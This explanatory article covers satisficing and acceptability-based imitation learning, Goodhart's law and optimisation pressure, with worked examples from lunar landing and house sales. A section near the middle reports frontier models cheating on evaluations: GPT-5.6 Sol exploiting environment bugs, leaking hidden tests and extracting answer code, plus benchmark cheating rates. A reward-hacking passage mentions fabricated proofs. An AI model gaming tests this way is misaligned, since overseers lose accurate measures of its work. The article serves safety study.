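# Satisficing and acceptability in imitation learning, and what they do to limit optimisation

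## Imitation learning, reward maximisation and imperfect goals

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the imitator, learns a task from recordings of a person or program, the demonstrator, doing it. Engineers use it when writing the goal down by hand works badly. For example, a formula for good driving tends to leave something out, but recordings of people driving are easy to collect.

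Most standard imitation learning methods treat the demonstrator as close to the best possible performer, or at least as someone whose average performance is worth matching. But people often satisfice, meaning they choose an option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best one. A newer approach therefore requires only that the imitator's behaviour be acceptable to the demonstrator. Such an imitator might also optimise a badly specified goal less strongly, which would matter for AI safety, but that needs a separate argument.

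### A lander and its pilot

*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its method with a simulated lunar lander, a standard small test problem in which a pilot fires a craft's engines as it falls towards a landing pad. The state is the situation at one moment, here the craft's position, speed, tilt and rotation. An action is what the pilot does in that moment, such as firing the main engine or doing nothing. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt, from the start to a landing or a crash. A policy is the rule by which a pilot or a program chooses actions, possibly at random, in each state. The imitator has to learn a policy because the next descent will start with a different drift, and replaying recorded engine burns would miss the pad.

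A cost function turns a trajectory into a number that is larger the worse the attempt went. (A reward is the same thing with the sign flipped.) In ordinary reinforcement learning the system tries actions, observes the cost and adjusts its policy to lower it. An imitator never observes the demonstrator's cost. What it usually does have is a set of cost features, measured quantities of a trajectory that are better when smaller. For the lander, Shah and colleagues give the horizontal distance from the pad and the angular velocity as examples. Many methods then assume that the true cost is a weighted sum of such features,

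$$\mathrm{cost}_w(\xi)=\sum_k w_k f_k(\xi),$$

where $\xi$ is the trajectory, $f_k(\xi)$ is its total on feature $k$, and the weights $w_k$ are unknown.

We can sometimes compare two trajectories without knowing the weights. Suppose one landing totals 2 on distance and 3 on rotation, and another totals 5 and 4. The first is no worse on every cost feature, so it Pareto-dominates the second, and the dominance is strict because it is also better on at least one. A third landing at 1 and 9 neither dominates the first nor is dominated by it. *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) builds its method on this relation, using subdominance to measure how far a trajectory is from beating a demonstration on every feature by a margin. Dominance is useful because, as the paper states in a theorem, a trajectory $\xi$ that Pareto-dominates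 a demonstration $\tilde\xi$ has no higher total cost than $\tilde\xi$ under any non-negative weights. This follows because each term $w_k\,(f_k(\xi)-f_k(\tilde\xi))$ is zero or negative, and so is their sum. The result holds even if every demonstrator weighs the features differently, but it depends on having the right features.

### The standard methods

Behavioural cloning trains an imitator on pairs of states and actions to predict what the pilot did in each state, using the same tools that are used to label photographs. It needs no simulator and no theory of what the pilot wanted. But small errors compound, as Ziebart and colleagues point out. A clone that fires slightly late drifts into a tilt that the pilot never got into, and makes more errors because the recordings don't cover it. With several noisy pilots, the best the method can generally do is learn the most common action, on the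 assumption that what demonstrators usually do is right.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a cost function under which the observed behaviour would be close to optimal. An early version, Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, trains a policy until its expected total on every cost feature equals the average over the demonstrations. Because cost is a weighted sum of these features, the imitator's expected cost then equals the demonstrations' average cost, whatever the pilot's weights are. This also means the imitator does no better than that average. If half the pilots total 2 on distance and half total 10, a perfectly matched imitator averages 6. Syed and Schapire later found a way to do at least as well as the average under the worst possible weights, given only that the designer knows which direction is better on each feature. Their guarantee is still relative to the average, so an imitator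 that beats a mediocre average may still do worse than the good pilots.

Feature matching leaves a loose end, since many different policies can match the same averages. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning picks the most random distribution over trajectories that still matches them. In a deterministic simulator this comes out as

$$P(\xi)\propto e^{-\mathrm{cost}_w(\xi)},$$

so each extra unit of cost makes a trajectory about 2.7 times less likely. The assumption about the demonstrator is looser here: pilots make mistakes, but they make expensive mistakes rarely. An engineer can then take the fitted cost function and optimise it harder than any pilot did, which at least opens the way to better-than-human landings. The weak point, according to Ziebart and colleagues, is bad outliers. Under the formula a dreadful landing should almost never occur, so when the data contain a few of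 them, the fitted weights have to bend to make them less improbable, and the trade-offs of the good pilots get lost.

Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, trains two models against each other. A discriminator learns to tell the demonstrator's actions from the policy's, and the policy learns to make the discriminator fail. At the ideal end point the two sets of actions are indistinguishable, so the policy has also copied the demonstrator's sloppy habits. Shah and colleagues discuss GAIL under behavioural cloning and argue that neither can outperform the demonstrator, apart from averaging away some noise. Both rest on the assumption that the demonstrator's behaviour, as it stands, is the target.

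T-REX, a method for learning from ranked demonstrations, needs much less from the pilot. Someone ranks the recorded landings from worst to best. The method cuts them into snippets, fits a reward function that scores snippets from better landings higher, and trains a reinforcement learner to maximise that function. All the landings can be poor, as long as the ranking is right and the trend it reveals continues beyond the best of them. Ranking takes human labour, so researchers have tried to automate it, for instance by assuming that a policy learned from the demonstrations ranks above a more random one. Ziebart and colleagues object that real data can violate such assumptions. For example, the automatic ranking can mislead if most of the pilots were terrible.

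T-REX ends by searching for whatever scores best on an estimated reward, and so does maximum-entropy learning when someone optimises its cost function. The harm from errors in the estimate depends a great deal on how strongly the search optimises it.

### Why a good proxy fails under selection

A proxy is the measured goal a system optimises in place of what its designers want. Suppose an engineer defines the lander's cost function using only its distance and rotation totals. Across ordinary landings these totals track quality fairly well, because pilots who stay over the pad and keep the craft steady also tend to land well. But a strong optimiser could learn to hover, level and motionless, over the centre of the pad until the simulation ends, which keeps both totals near zero without ever landing. No pilot flies like this, so the engineer could not have seen the problem in the recordings.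 The hover even Pareto-dominates practically every real landing on those two features, so Pareto dominance does not protect against a missing feature.

The general name for this is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it as a target. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes four mechanisms behind it. The mildest, regressional Goodhart, requires only noise. Suppose the proxy is the true value plus an independent error, both normally distributed around zero with the same spread. Then an option that scores 4 on the proxy has an expected true value of only 2, because high scores are partly due to luck. The highest scorer is still the best choice available, but its true value is on average lower than its score. A designer can correct for this by shrinking the estimate, provided the assumptions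 about the noise are right.

Extremal Goodhart is worse, and the hovering lander is an example of it. It occurs when optimisation moves outside the range in which the correlation between proxy and goal was observed, to where the relation between them is different. Demski and Garrabrant stress that weak optimisation may show no sign of trouble before strong optimisation fails abruptly. They add causal Goodhart, where proxy and goal correlate but the proxy does not cause the goal (carrying an umbrella does not make it rain), and adversarial Goodhart, where another agent manipulates the proxy. In their view, the problems appear in roughly this order as optimisation increases: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial.

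Language models have the same problem with a much larger space to search. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write $r^*(x,y)$ for what developers want from an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the score that training uses instead. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation shifts probability towards answers that raise $\tilde r$ while lowering $r^*$. They explain that any practical score compresses a rich goal into a single number, so very different answers can score the same. A fabricated proof may get the same mark as a valid one, and is often easier to produce. Early in training, higher scores go with better answers. Later, the model reaches kinds of answer that were rare in the data used to build the scorer, and the score becomes a much less reliable guide to their quality.

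All of this depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly a procedure shifts behaviour away from where it started and towards high proxy scores. The simplest example is best-of-N, which draws N candidates from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Suppose one in a thousand of the model's answers is bad but gets the top score because of a flaw in the scorer. With N = 1, the user sees such an answer 0.1% of the time. With N = 100, this rises to about 10%, and with N = 1,000 to about 63%. The model and the scorer are the same in each case, so the increase comes from selection alone.

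One common way to measure the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which gives the departure of a distribution $P$ from another distribution $Q$ as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two are identical. If a policy started out choosing between two actions evenly and now takes one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. If $P$ ever does something that $Q$ never does, it is infinite. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common procedure that trains a model against a learned score of human preferences, the objective subtracts a multiple of this quantity. Wang and colleagues write it as

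$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\tilde r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

with $\pi$ the policy in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model it started from and $\beta$ the price of moving away. (Quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution, limit the pressure by a different route.) The penalty charges for distance alone. It takes no account of whether the move was towards better answers or towards fooling the scorer.

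### A current case: GPT-5.6 Sol

The gap between a score and the thing it stands for can be very large. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes how METR measures an AI agent's ability by its 50% time horizon. Staff estimate how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, mostly by timing them. They then run the agent on each task six times and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%. Software can check the results automatically, so a pass is a proxy for having done the task.

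In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same agent setup. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task forbids as cheating. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

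The horizon estimate depends on how those runs are counted. METR's standard practice is to count them as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, and excluding them gives 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR considers none of these a robust measurement, and its task suite was in any case unreliable above 16 hours. Even the lowest estimate may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-run trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

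METR has since added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These let the suite measure longer time horizons, but they don't by themselves settle how to score cheating.

GPT-5.6 Sol is not the only model that cheats. CheatBench, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety, put the chance of cheating at 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for xAI's Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. A tracker from the security company Gray Swan gives the same Claude model 4.1%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, so the measured rate depends on the test. IT Brew links cheating to training that rewards checkable outcomes. METR's figures can't confirm that link because they come from testing a finished model, and METR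 notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

None of the standard imitation methods was designed for a demonstrator who aims only for good enough, such as a pilot who wants to land safely and cares little about anything else. Cloning reproduces the pilot's sloppiness, and inferring a reward to maximise wrongly assumes that the pilot was trying to do as well as possible. What should an imitator learn from such a demonstrator? If it learns to be acceptable to the demonstrator, will it pursue an imperfect goal less hard once it meets the standard, or will it keep optimising with the standard as its new proxy?

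## Satisficing as a rule of choice

Herbert Simon developed the idea of satisficing in the 1950s as an alternative to "economic man", the figure in economic theory who knows all his options, ranks every outcome and picks the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he argued that there was no evidence that people do, or even could do, such calculations in choices of any complexity.

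Simon proposed a simpler procedure in which the chooser sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, looks at options one at a time, and takes the first that leads only to satisfactory outcomes. The aspiration level is the line between the two kinds of outcome. For example, someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and sell to the first buyer who offers it. Simon introduced the verb "satisfice" a year later, in a 1956 paper on how simple a choice mechanism could be and still produce the main features of adaptive behaviour. He wrote that organisms satisfice well enough to get by and do not generally optimise.

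Satisficing can greatly reduce the amount of search. A chess player who satisfices needs only a move that leads to a clearly won position whatever the opponent replies. There are about $10^{24}$ legal continuations over the next sixteen moves, eight by each side. Simon tried a procedure like this on two middle-game positions and, by his own rough estimate, had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each. The method works only if the player can recognise a won position.

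Many choices involve several pay-offs with no common unit, such as the salary, climate and pleasantness of a job. Simon gave each pay-off its own level $k_i$ and counted an outcome as satisfactory only if $V_i \ge k_i$ for every $i$. The chooser then never has to decide how much salary a better climate is worth. (Acceptability sets, which describe what a demonstrator will accept, have the same form.)

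Nothing guarantees that any option will meet the level, or that only one will. Simon's main remedy was to let the level move, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find. He left the exact formula open. One simple version is

$$A_{t+1}=A_t+\eta\,(u_t-A_t),$$

where $A_t$ is the current level, $u_t$ is the value of the latest option and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets the speed. With $\eta=0.25$, a seller who hopes for $15,000 and hears $13,000 lowers the level to $14,500. A chooser can also keep the level and look for options outside the set first considered. Simon thought that more persistent choosers would rely more on this.

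Raising the aspiration level can make satisficing less effective at limiting optimisation. If the level rises whenever it is easy to meet, fewer and fewer options remain satisfactory, and over many rounds the satisficer may come close to choosing the best one. Simon thought this was useful because it narrows the satisfactory options to nearly one.

### Four rules that share the name

People use "satisficing" for at least four different rules. Below, $u(x)$ is the value of option $x$ and $A$ is the aspiration level.

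1. Stop at the first adequate option. Examine $x_1, x_2, \dots$ in order and take $x_\tau$, where $\tau=\min\{t: u(x_t)\ge A\}$.
2. Take any option above the threshold, meaning any member of $\{x: u(x)\ge A\}$. Something else, such as habit or a coin toss, has to settle which one.
3. Maximise the probability of clearing the threshold, $\max_x P(u(x)\ge A)$.
4. Maximise one goal subject to thresholds on the others, $\max_x u_1(x)$ with $u_k(x)\ge A_k$ for every other goal $k$.

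Suppose a seller has five offers, listed in order of arrival and all still open. Some buyers may lower their offers after a survey.

| Buyer | Final price | Expected price | Chance of at least $15,000 | Weeks to complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | $14,000 for certain | $14,000 | 0% | 3 |
| Brown | $16,000 (90%) or $14,000 (10%) | $15,800 | 90% | 6 |
| Clark | $15,500 for certain | $15,500 | 100% | 6 |
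| Davis | $20,000 (80%) or $12,000 (20%) | $18,400 | 80% | 8 |
| Evans | $25,000 (70%) or $10,000 (30%) | $20,500 | 70% | 20 |

A seller who wants an expected price of at least $15,000 and stops at the first adequate offer turns down Adams and sells to Brown. A seller willing to take any offer above the threshold could choose Brown, Clark, Davis or Evans. One who wants the best chance of getting $15,000 chooses Clark. One who wants the highest expected price chooses Evans, or Davis if the sale has to be completed within eight weeks. Simon's own procedure is stricter than the first rule as applied here, because it requires every possible outcome to be satisfactory. A seller following it would reject Brown, who might pay only $14,000, and accept Clark.

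The third rule is equivalent to maximising expected value with a pay-off of 1 for clearing the threshold and 0 for missing it. It can also favour large risks. If the seller's threshold rises to $25,000, the rule switches from Clark's certain $15,500 to Evans, the riskiest buyer, because nobody else has any chance of paying that much.

The fourth rule also requires finding an extreme, but only on one goal and within limits. Simon explained the difference between satisficing and optimising using linear programming, where a plan is feasible if it satisfies a list of inequalities, and optimising means finding the best feasible plan. His satisficer adds a minimum pay-off to the list and stops once it finds a plan that satisfies every inequality. Only the first two rules do not require a search for the best option, and the second still permits Evans, the maximiser's choice.

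### Satisficing and the cost of search

A satisficer differs from a maximiser who takes the time and effort of searching into account. In an appendix to his 1955 paper, Simon works out what such a maximiser would have to do when selling a house. Each day, the seller should set an acceptance price equal to the expected sale price if the house does not sell that day and all later acceptance prices are set optimally. If there is a final deadline, the seller can calculate these prices by working backwards from it.

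Suppose a seller must sell a house within three days and receives one offer a day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000. On day three the seller takes whatever comes, which averages $15,000, so on day two any offer above $15,000 is worth taking. Half of day-two offers are above $15,000, and these average $17,500. The other half of the time, the seller waits and gets $15,000 on average. Reaching day two is therefore worth an average of $16,250, so on day one any offer above that is worth taking. If each extra day costs $500, the lowest offer worth taking falls to about $15,500 on day one and $14,500 on day two.

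This seller also stops at the first offer above a threshold, so an observer who saw only one sale could not tell the two kinds of seller apart. But the maximiser's threshold depends on the costs and on the whole distribution of future offers. If waiting were free and unlimited, the maximiser would hold out for almost $20,000, whereas a satisficer with a fixed level of $15,000 would sell as before. Simon argued that people generally don't know the distribution or the cost of searching it. His satisficing seller starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts roughly. He allowed that a chooser might adjust the aspiration level in a rational way, so the two approaches can overlap.

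How well satisficing works depends on what the chooser knows. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) surveyed more than 60 years of research and found that satisficing typically does worse than optimisation under risk, when the chooser knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. They found that it can be highly effective under uncertainty, when the chooser lacks this information. The three-day sale above is a case of risk, so the optimal acceptance prices do best there by construction.

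### Declining something better that costs nothing

The philosopher Michael Slote defended a much more radical claim than Simon's. In *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, he argued that a rational person may seek less than the best for herself, and may sometimes even reject what is better. He admitted that this would at first seem bizarre, given the philosophical tradition. In one of his examples, an office worker is neither hungry nor completely full. She would enjoy one of the free snacks next to her desk, but she feels fine as she is and doesn't take one.

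The argument needs three premises:

1. An option can be good enough for someone by a standard that does not depend on what else is available.
2. That an option is good enough is a reason to choose it.
3. This reason can be sufficient even when the person knows of a better option that costs no more.

If all three are true, declining the snack can be rational. Philip Pettit, who debated Slote in 1984, rejected the third. Going without and having the snack are both good enough, so being good enough cannot explain choosing the worse option over the better one. The office worker would enjoy the snack, which is a reason to prefer it, and she has no reason to prefer going without. If she did have one, such as not wanting to become greedy, going without might be best for her overall, in which case she would no longer be declining something better.

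The main question is whether a rational choice needs a reason for taking one option over another. A defender of Slote can say that it doesn't. If a colleague asks someone why she left the snack, "I didn't need it" is a normal answer, and few people would call her irrational. Pettit can reply that the answer sounds reasonable because we imagine some small unstated benefit in leaving it. His position seems stronger the more fully the example rules out such a benefit. It is weaker when there is no best option. Someone who can choose any finite number of extra happy days could always have chosen more, so every choice would be irrational if rationality required choosing the best.

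The dispute doesn't extend to ordinary search, where people don't know all their options. The philosopher Chris Tucker (2017) uses "submaximizing" for choosing an option when a better one is available, and reports a consensus that this can be appropriate in such cases. People may take the best option they know of if it is good enough. Tucker cites Pettit among those who accept this.

Even if Slote is right, his argument shows only that it is permissible to stop at good enough. It gives no reason against taking more, so a satisficer who chooses Evans breaks no rule. Whether a satisficing agent is safe therefore depends partly on how it chooses among the options that are good enough.

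### When the level is out of reach

*Satisficing and Substantive Values*, by the philosopher Thomas Hurka, distinguishes two kinds of threshold. An absolute threshold is a fixed level, such as 60 on a scale of 0 to 100. A comparative threshold requires a reasonable percentage of the largest improvement the agent can make. An absolute threshold higher than the agent can reach does not prevent maximising. Suppose things stand at 20 and the agent could raise them to at most 40. Under the absolute threshold of 60, the agent has to do everything possible, as a maximiser would, while a comparative threshold of half the possible improvement requires only 30. If things already stand at 70 and could reach 90, the absolute threshold requires nothing and the comparative one requires 80.

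Researchers have studied the same situation in bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with unknown average rewards and learns only from those it tries. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analysed a rule called Risk-sensitive Satisficing. It values action $i$ at

$$I_i=\frac{n_i}{N}\,(\bar r_i-A),$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has tried the action, $N$ is its total number of trials and $\bar r_i$ is the action's average reward so far. The value is thus the action's share of past trials multiplied by its surplus or shortfall against the aspiration level. At each step the agent takes the action with the highest value.

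Suppose the level is 0.6 and the agent has tried one action 80 times and another 20 times. If their averages are 0.7 and 0.75, their values are 0.08 and 0.03, so the agent chooses the more familiar action despite its lower average. If the averages are instead 0.5 and 0.4, the values are −0.08 and −0.04, and the agent chooses the less familiar action, again despite its lower average. Shinriki and colleagues compare this to foraging animals, which tend to prefer reliable food when their expected intake meets their needs and variable food when it falls short.

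Adding $A$ to every value leaves the ranking unchanged and gives

$$q_i=\Big(1-\frac{n_i}{N}\Big)A+\frac{n_i}{N}\,\bar r_i.$$

The agent therefore treats an action it has rarely tried as if its average reward were close to the aspiration level. This also affects actions it has abandoned. In one simulation, two actions gave a reward 20% and 80% of the time, and the aspiration level was 0.6. The researchers made the agent alternate between the actions for 100 steps and then let it choose by the rule. The agent dropped the worse action, and its estimate for that action drifted back up towards 0.6, even though the agent had kept all the data. If the action's observed average was exactly 0.2, the formula gives an estimate of 0.4 at step 100 and 0.58 at step 1,000.

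Whether the agent settles depends on the level $A$. Multiplying $I_i$ by $N$ gives $n_i(\bar r_i-A)$, which ranks the actions in the same order. Each trial of action $i$ changes this quantity, on average, by the action's true mean reward minus $A$. If $A$ lies between the best and second-best means, the quantity rises on average when the agent tries the best action and falls when it tries any other. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi had already proved that the total loss from choosing worse actions then stays finite. But only the best action is satisfactory at this level, so satisficing and optimising coincide.

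If the level is above every mean, each action loses value whenever the agent tries it, so the agent keeps switching. Each action's share of the trials tends to become inversely proportional to how far its mean falls below the level. With a level of 1 and two actions that pay off 80% and 50% of the time, the agent ends up taking the worse action about 29% of the time, indefinitely. In a test with a level of 1.0 and eight actions with random pay-off probabilities, averaged over 1,000 runs, regret (the running total of what the agent loses by not always taking the best action) grew linearly.

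They then let the agent lower its level as evidence came in. Let $g$ be the action with the best average so far. For every other action $j$, the adjusted version calculates

$$A_j=\bar r_g+\frac{\bar r_g-\bar r_j}{e^{n_jD_j}-1},$$

where $D_j$ is the KL divergence of a yes-or-no reward with average $\bar r_j$ from one with average $\bar r_g$. The new level is the largest $A_j$, or the original level if that is lower. With only two actions, averaging 0.8 and 0.5, the level is about 0.84 after ten trials of the worse one and just over 0.80 after twenty. In the eight-action test this produced less regret than keeping the level at 1.0, and less than a rival satisficing algorithm called SAT-UCB⁺. The test used only yes-or-no rewards with unchanging probabilities, and the finite-loss proof does not cover a moving level.

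The adjusted threshold always stays above the best average reward seen so far, so no action ever counts as good enough, and the agent becomes more like an optimiser. Ordinary regret favours this because it penalises every choice other than the best, including adequate ones. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) uses satisficing regret, which adds up only the shortfalls below the threshold, so an agent that settles on an adequate action accumulates no more regret.

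*Multi-User mmWave Beam and Rate Adaptation via Combinatorial Satisficing Bandits* (2026) describes another bandit algorithm, which chooses radio beams and data rates for several users and has a target for average throughput. If no assignment can reach the target, the algorithm eventually only optimises, and the expected number of rounds it spends outside its optimising procedure is finite. Its regret over $T$ rounds then grows no faster than about $(\log T)^2$. Going from a thousand rounds to a million multiplies that bound by four, whereas regret that grows linearly would increase a thousandfold.

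In these bandit problems, the researchers supply the starting level or target. An imitation learner usually has only the demonstrations and must infer from them what the demonstrator would accept.

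## Acceptability to a demonstrator

Shah and colleagues treat a demonstration as evidence of what the demonstrator finds acceptable, rather than what is nearly optimal. If pilots are near-optimal, a jerky lunar landing suggests that the pilot gives little weight to rotation, since otherwise they would have kept the craft steady. If pilots satisfice, the pilot may care a good deal about rotation, and the landing suggests only that this much was tolerable. A novice, for example, may be content with a slow, jerky landing because the craft didn't crash.

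Their definition builds acceptability out of individual standards. A standard consists of cost weights $w$, a threshold $\nu$, a start time $t$ and an end time $t'$. A trajectory $\xi$ meets the standard if and only if

$$\mathrm{cost}_w(\xi_{t:t'})<\nu,$$

where $\xi_{t:t'}$ is the part of the trajectory between the two times. The acceptability set $\Omega$ contains all the demonstrator's standards, and a trajectory is acceptable if and only if it meets every one of them. For example, a pilot might want a total distance from the pad below 3 over the whole descent, and total rotation below 1 over the last ten seconds. A landing with a distance of 2 and a final rotation of 1.5 is unacceptable to this pilot, and a better distance can't make up for it. Simon's satisficer, with a separate level for each pay-off, is the special case in which every standard puts all its weight on one feature. Other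 weights allow trade-offs, such as distance plus half the rotation staying below 7.

The acceptable set can differ between demonstrations, even when they come from the same person. Shah and colleagues mention growing experience, fatigue and the weather as reasons. A pilot might accept a distance of up to 10 in the first week and at most 3 a month later, but settle for 5 at the end of a long day.

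The imitator never learns these sets. If a pilot is satisfied with landing at a distance of 2, any threshold on distance must have been above 2, but it could have been 2.1 or 20. Shah and colleagues therefore look for the policy whose trajectories are most likely to be acceptable to the people who gave demonstrations it has not seen. This maximises the probability of meeting a threshold, so training still searches for a maximum.

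### Why averages are not enough

Suppose two pilots, Ruth and Omar, each record one landing. Ruth cares only that distance is below 3, and Omar cares only that rotation is below 3. The imitator is not given these criteria.

| Landing | Distance | Rotation | Acceptable to Ruth | Acceptable to Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's demonstration | 2 | 8 | Yes | No |
| Omar's demonstration | 8 | 2 | No | Yes |
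| Equal to the average | 5 | 5 | No | No |
| Better than the average | 4 | 4 | No | No |
| Dominates both demonstrations | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

Behavioural cloning trains a model to predict a demonstrator's actions. If Ruth would fire a side engine to get back over the pad in a situation where Omar would steady the craft, a clone trained on both pilots gives each action a probability of about one half. The clone chooses again at every step, so it may switch between the two styles and finish with a landing that neither pilot would accept. Shah and colleagues point out that the prediction loss a clone minimises may not match what the pilots care about.

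Feature matching fails differently, because it fixes only the imitator's average. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it can return several policies and mix them by picking one at random at the start of each attempt. An imitator could therefore match the average of 5 and 5 by landing at 5 and 5 every time, which neither pilot would ever accept, or by tossing a coin between Ruth's style and Omar's, in which case each pilot would accept half of its landings. Feature matching gives the same guarantee in both cases. Abbeel and Ng also suggest that the designer could test the returned policies by hand and pick one with acceptable performance. With $k$ features, the designer need not test more than $k+1$ policies, but the designer then judges what is acceptable.

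The worst-case method of Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treats learning as a game in which the imitator chooses a mixed policy $\psi$ and an opponent then chooses the weights that make it look worst. With costs in place of their rewards, the value of the game is

$$v^*=\max_{\psi}\min_{w}\; w\cdot\big(\bar f-f(\psi)\big),$$

where $\bar f$ is the demonstrators' average on each feature, $f(\psi)$ is the imitator's expected total, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The opponent puts all the weight on the feature with the smallest improvement. A landing at 4 and 4 improves on the average by 1 whatever the weights are, and both pilots still reject it.

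The two aims can even rank policies in opposite orders. If 4 and 4 is the best the craft can do on both features together, the worst-case method ranks it above copying Ruth, because copying her would be 3 worse than the average on rotation. But copying Ruth satisfies one of the two pilots, while landing at 4 and 4 satisfies neither.

Averages can also hide failures when there is only one pilot. If an imitator of Ruth alternates between distances of 0 and 5, its average of 2.5 is below her threshold, but she rejects every landing at 5. Shah and colleagues say that matching or beating the average secures the aspiration level only in expectation.

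A landing at 2 and 2 satisfies both pilots, and the imitator doesn't need to know which of them it is flying for. *Value-Aligned Imitation via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, suggests that this is possible when people aspire to much less than the system can do. It gets harder as demonstrations accumulate, because a landing that dominates all of them has to be at least as good on each feature as whichever demonstration did best on that feature.

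### The dominance theorem

If a trajectory Pareto-dominates a demonstration, its cost is no higher than the demonstration's under any non-negative weights. Ziebart and colleagues call such behaviour unambiguously better, and Shah and colleagues use the same fact to guarantee acceptability to the demonstrator.

**Theorem.** Suppose a demonstration $\tilde\xi$ met all of its author's standards, and that each standard covers the whole trajectory and uses a cost of the form

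$$c(\xi)=\sum_k w_k\,g_k\big(f_k(\xi)\big),$$

with non-negative weights $w_k$ and functions $g_k$ that never decrease. If a trajectory $\xi$ Pareto-dominates $\tilde\xi$ on the features $f_k$, then $\xi$ is acceptable to the author of $\tilde\xi$.

**Proof.** Take any one of the author's standards, with cost $c$ and threshold $\nu$. Since $g_k$ never decreases, dominance gives $g_k(f_k(\xi))\le g_k(f_k(\tilde\xi))$ for every $k$. The result for non-negative weights then applies, so

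$$c(\xi)\le c(\tilde\xi)<\nu,$$

where the second inequality holds because the demonstration met the standard. The same argument applies to every standard in the set, so $\xi$ is acceptable.

Shah and colleagues state the result for a trajectory with zero subdominance, which beats the demonstration on every feature by a margin. Such a trajectory Pareto-dominates the demonstration, and the proof requires only that. The functions $g_k$ let a pilot treat a distance of 4 as far more than twice as bad as a distance of 2. The weights and thresholds can take any values the premises allow, so the imitator can meet the thresholds without estimating either.

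An acceptable trajectory need not dominate the demonstration. A landing at 2.5 and 9 is acceptable to Ruth but does not dominate hers, so counting only dominating trajectories can understate how often an imitator's trajectories are acceptable. The theorem covers only the standards that applied to the recorded attempt. If Ruth's standards rise with practice, a landing that dominates her old demonstration may no longer be acceptable to her.

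### When the premises fail

The features have to include everything the demonstrator cares about. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, T-REX learned to balance a pole on a moving cart almost perfectly, but it moved the cart from side to side much more than the demonstrators had. The comparison revealed this problem because the features included the cart's position and velocity. If the researchers had measured only the pole's angle and angular velocity, such a run could have dominated the demonstrations and still been unacceptable to the demonstrators.

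Shah and colleagues also describe a case in which a failed attempt dominates a successful one. The single feature adds 10 for every state except success, which adds 0. A demonstration that succeeds after four other states totals 40, and an imitator that succeeds after six totals 60. An attempt that fails in its third state totals only 30, so it dominates the successful demonstration. They compare this to reward gaming in reinforcement learning and correct it by adding a fixed amount for each missing step when an attempt ends early. Adding 10 for each of two missing steps would raise the failed attempt's total to 50. This works because the designer already knows that ending early can be a way of failing.

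For the theorem to guarantee an imitator acceptable to the demonstrator, the designer must also know which direction is better on each feature, and the demonstrator must agree. Syed and Schapire tested their method on a simulated highway with a "bad" expert who drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The expert had 2.23 collisions per second. The imitator had none, stayed on the road and drove faster, because Syed and Schapire had specified that speed is good and collisions are bad. Most people would call this a success, but a demonstrator who wanted collisions would find the imitator unacceptable.

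When it is unknown whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. The value of their game then falls to zero, and the method goes back to mimicking the expert. Pareto dominance becomes just as restrictive, because an imitator that must be no higher on both speed and minus speed has to match the demonstration's speed exactly. No trajectory can then dominate two demonstrations with different speeds.

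Some features can be bad at both extremes. A driver, for example, may dislike both a very short gap to the car ahead and a very long one. If the designer counts a shorter gap as worse by using the negative of the gap as the cost feature, a car that hangs back 300 metres dominates a demonstration with a gap of 30 metres when everything else is equal, even though other drivers keep cutting in. The designer can instead measure the distance from an ideal gap, but then has to know the ideal, which may vary between drivers. Choosing an ideal is easier for the lander's tilt, because it is obviously upright. Shah and colleagues square the tilt angle, so leaning either way counts as worse.

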